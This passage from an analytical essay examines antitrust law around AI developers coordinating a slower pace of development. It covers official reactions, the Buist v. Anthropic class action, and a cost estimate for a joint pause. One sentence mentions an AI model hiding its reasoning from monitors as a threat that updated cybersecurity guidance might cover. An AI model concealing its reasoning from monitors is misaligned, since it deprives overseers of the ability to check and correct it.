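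The missing letter is stronger evidence about some types of cooperation than others. The department would probably have approved tests of rivals' released models, so the failure to ask suggests that legal fear was not the main obstacle. For a joint pause, a careful lawyer might advise a company not to ask, because the answer would likely be no and the refusal would be published.

Developers could also have used the agencies' inquiry to describe safety projects they had abandoned for lack of guidance. If any did, their examples have not come up in the public argument over the waiver. Such an example would support the antitrust explanation better than another general statement that the law is unclear.

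### How officials and lawmakers responded

Ferguson gave the first public response from the Trump administration. Speaking at Georgetown University on 15 September, he said he was suspicious of antitrust exemptions, but presented this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, he was alarmed that companies were asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. His remark about "moat-digging" referred to how the two can reinforce each other. If new rules make it expensive to enter a market, an exemption lets the companies already in it coordinate without a newcomer undercutting them.

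Woodward was more welcoming. He offered meetings and said the administration was considering whether to update the government's cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. He meant the agencies' April 2014 statement on cyber threat information, which covers technical details, such as a malware signature or a method of blocking the malware, but not prices, output or business plans.

An updated statement could help in cases that resemble hacking but don't quite fit the old wording, such as a model that hides its reasoning from monitors or a warning that a new model can help design a pathogen. It would help much less with talks about the pace of AI development, because competitors can learn something about when a company will launch its next product from a proposed limit on training, but almost nothing from a malware signature.

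Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan, who led the two agencies under President Biden, both think existing law is sufficient. Kanter told The Verge that legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Khan argued that the government doesn't need companies to restrain themselves by agreement, because AI is not exempt from existing law and the government can already act against dangerous or defective products.

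Kanter and Khan's confidence would be more helpful to a company lawyer if they had put more of it in writing. Under their leadership, the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines. A former official's remark on a podcast gives a company no protection, even if it describes the law accurately.

Practising lawyers differ in emphasis. Miller thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, and describes four ways to pursue it, which vary in protection and oversight. Holland & Knight stresses that existing safe harbours only partly protect agreements on pace, and that Congress may need to write a new one. The firm also warns of problems that no antitrust exemption would solve, including trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders. For example, a shareholder might sue over a pause even if Congress had made it legal under the Sherman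 Act.

Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk, but the politics are difficult. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, have proposed a bill on the subject. No exemption had become law when the consumers sued in September. To protect developers from suits like theirs, a bill would have to bar private and state claims as well as federal ones, as the 2015 cybersecurity law does for threat data. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI more tightly, though he signed the companies' voluntary accord at the end of September.

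### The case for calling the request a ruse

Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse but don't want developers to stop talking to each other. They propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government provides leadership, which implies that useful talks can go ahead without an antitrust exemption. Other critics give further reasons to think the request is a ruse.

Kanter's view of the law implies that developers are already allowed to do the safety work the public cares about. OpenAI acted in line with that view when it talked to two rivals and said it needed no waiver. Nobody had asked the Justice Department for a meeting. Critics can therefore argue that the companies must want the exemption for something other than ordinary safety work, most likely control over output. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the leading American developers a cartel, sees the proposal as one of several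 recent attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape AI rules.

The critics have some historical support. American railroads set freight rates jointly, and in the 1940s the federal government and the state of Georgia sued them for it. The railroads went to Congress, which in 1948 overrode President Truman's veto and exempted rate agreements from antitrust law if a federal commission had approved them. The railroads too had claimed to be protecting the public, from ruinous and chaotic competition.

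Existing law permits some safety work, but that doesn't show that the companies can do what they say they want without an exemption. Kanter was defending cooperation on safety and security. He did not suggest that rivals may lawfully agree on a pace of development, and Mondaq reads him as distinguishing between sharing information about threats and behaving like a cartel. If Amodei wants joint limits on pace, the law is a real obstacle, and the legality of sharing threat information doesn't remove it.

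Anthropic asked for clearer law two years before its chief executive published his essay, when it was not asking for a joint slowdown. That makes it less likely that its legal concern was an invented excuse, though it doesn't show that the company would make much use of an exemption. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that an exemption would be dangerous even if the people asking for it are sincere. A statute that let four companies limit their output for safety could later be used by successors who cared only about profit margins.

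### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for one of these services.

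The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial.

Their account of the agreement runs as follows.

1. In July, employees of several developers signed their open letter to the government on pacing AI, which acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.
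2. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which the plaintiffs treat as an offer.
3. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it the same day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.
4. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane confirmed that three of the companies were already working together.

According to Stan, the plaintiffs use the waiver request as evidence. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they meant to go ahead regardless. The complaint cites press reports and executives' public statements, but no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

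The plaintiffs don't dispute that AI is dangerous. They accept that each company may slow down alone, and that the companies may lobby for regulation or for an exemption. But they argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court took much the same position in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), when it rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

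### How strong the case is

The suit's greatest weakness is the lack of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the companies' similar conduct was just as consistent with each company acting on its own. Under that ruling, plaintiffs must state facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand a defendant's records.

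Public agreement with Amodei's essay is not a commitment to act on it. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" includes no promise about what SpaceXAI will train or when. Altman's clearest promise, to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, does not restrict what the company sells. Amodei presented joint limits as a later step that would need government help, which suggests that he thought no such agreement existed yet. The companies also kept releasing products.

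The plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving harm, because they sued six days after the main alleged agreement, when subscribers had had little time to lose anything. To win damages, they would need to show which improvements the companies would have released without the agreement and what those improvements were worth. To get an injunction, they need to show only that the agreement threatens to harm them.

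The July letter helps the plaintiffs less than it seems to, because it came from employees and asked the government to act. The waiver request raises a similar issue, because the plaintiffs say that companies may ask for an exemption but also use the request as evidence against them. This is awkward for the plaintiffs, but their argument could still succeed. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed judges to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to explain the purpose of other conduct.

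The plaintiffs' strongest fact is probably Lehane's confirmation of the talks. Public support for a slower pace, followed by news that three of the supporters had met privately, is stronger evidence of an agreement than matching opinions alone. Passengers used similar evidence in a 2015 US lawsuit that accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered. They relied partly on the airlines' executives having publicly praised "capacity discipline". A judge let the case proceed the following year. Southwest and American later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting that they had broken the law, and in 2023 the judge refused to end the case against Delta and United. However, the passengers had years of data on seats and fares, and the AI subscribers have nothing comparable.

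Most of the known activity in *Buist* has concerned procedure. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and send its part to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had denied the company's bid to separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). No ruling on whether the companies made an illegal agreement is publicly known.

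The fight over arbitration matters for antitrust risk in general. Consumer contracts often require customers to bring their claims one at a time, and few people will hire a lawyer over a slightly worse chatbot. If courts enforce that requirement, a developer faces much less risk of lawsuits from its subscribers. It could still be sued by business customers with large claims and by state attorneys general, who aren't parties to the contract.

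If the case gets past the early motions, the plaintiffs can ask for records of the three-company talks. The records might show whether the participants avoided the subject of pace because counsel told them to, or because nobody wanted to slow down. The companies would have to produce ordinary business messages, though they could withhold confidential legal advice.

### How much a suit could add to the price of a pause

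*Buist* shows that consumers will sue over public statements alone. A real joint pause would give them a much stronger case, so the potential legal cost is worth estimating and comparing with the lost sales.

Take four developers like the invented one in the three-month example, each with revenue of $5 billion a month. Their customers pay them $60 billion during a joint three-month pause. Suppose a court finds that the pause made the products worth 5% less than they would otherwise have been. The damages are $3 billion, and antitrust law triples them to $9 billion. If the four share the bill equally, each pays $2.25 billion. With a 50% chance of losing, the expected cost to each is

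*L* = 0.5 × $2.25 billion ≈ $1.1 billion.

In the earlier example, each developer lost *C* = $3.0 billion in sales when every rival paused too. Without an exemption, it therefore joins only if it values the pause at more than about $4.1 billion. An exemption would change the decision only of a developer that values the pause at between $3.0 billion and $4.1 billion, since one that values it at less would refuse anyway.

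On these numbers, commercial cost matters more than the law. That would reverse if customers lost 15% of the products' value instead of 5%, because *L* would rise to about $3.4 billion and exceed the lost sales. *L* is also an average, and in the worst case a court could make one defendant pay the full $9 billion. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a defendant in that position can't demand a contribution from the others. A cautious board might give the possibility of paying it all more weight than its probability alone suggests. The estimate leaves out legal fees and criminal penalties, but companies usually settle for much less than triple damages.

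Other lawsuits press developers to slow down. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta under California law, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

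These suits complicate the idea that developers have not paused because they fear legal liability. Continuing development also carries legal risk, which a pause might reduce. If a judge ordered all five companies to stop, Section 1 would not prevent them from complying. The nonprofits rely partly on warnings from Amodei and Musk, and the consumers rely on what executives said about slowing down. Company lawyers now have reason to dislike public statements about danger, whether their employer prefers to pause or to continue.

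### What changed after the consumers sued

Until 18 September, developers could only guess whether they would face an antitrust suit over pace. A suit was filed that day, but the commercial cost of cooperation stayed about the same. If antitrust risk strongly influences developers, they should have cut back some of their cooperation soon afterwards.

There is no visible sign that it did. Eleven days later, all four defendants signed the White House Accord, which includes a promise to meet regularly. By early October, companies were lobbying for the broad exemption, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were continuing with their plan for a standards body. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI withdrew its promise to admit outside evaluators. On 30 November, the leaders of both companies published proposals for limits on AI, a coincidence of timing that a lawyer worried about antitrust risk would have tried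 to avoid.

Most of this activity was legally fairly safe, so even a very cautious company could have continued with it. Abandoning the talks a week after the suit might also have looked like an admission. It would be more informative to know whether the three companies had been discussing the pace of training and then stopped, but they have not published an agenda from before or after 18 September.

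Amodei's public proposals changed in one respect, from limits that developers would agree among themselves to a waiting period set by statute. The change could mean that his company feared being sued, but it could also mean that the company had failed to persuade its rivals after two months of trying, or that it had preferred regulation all along.
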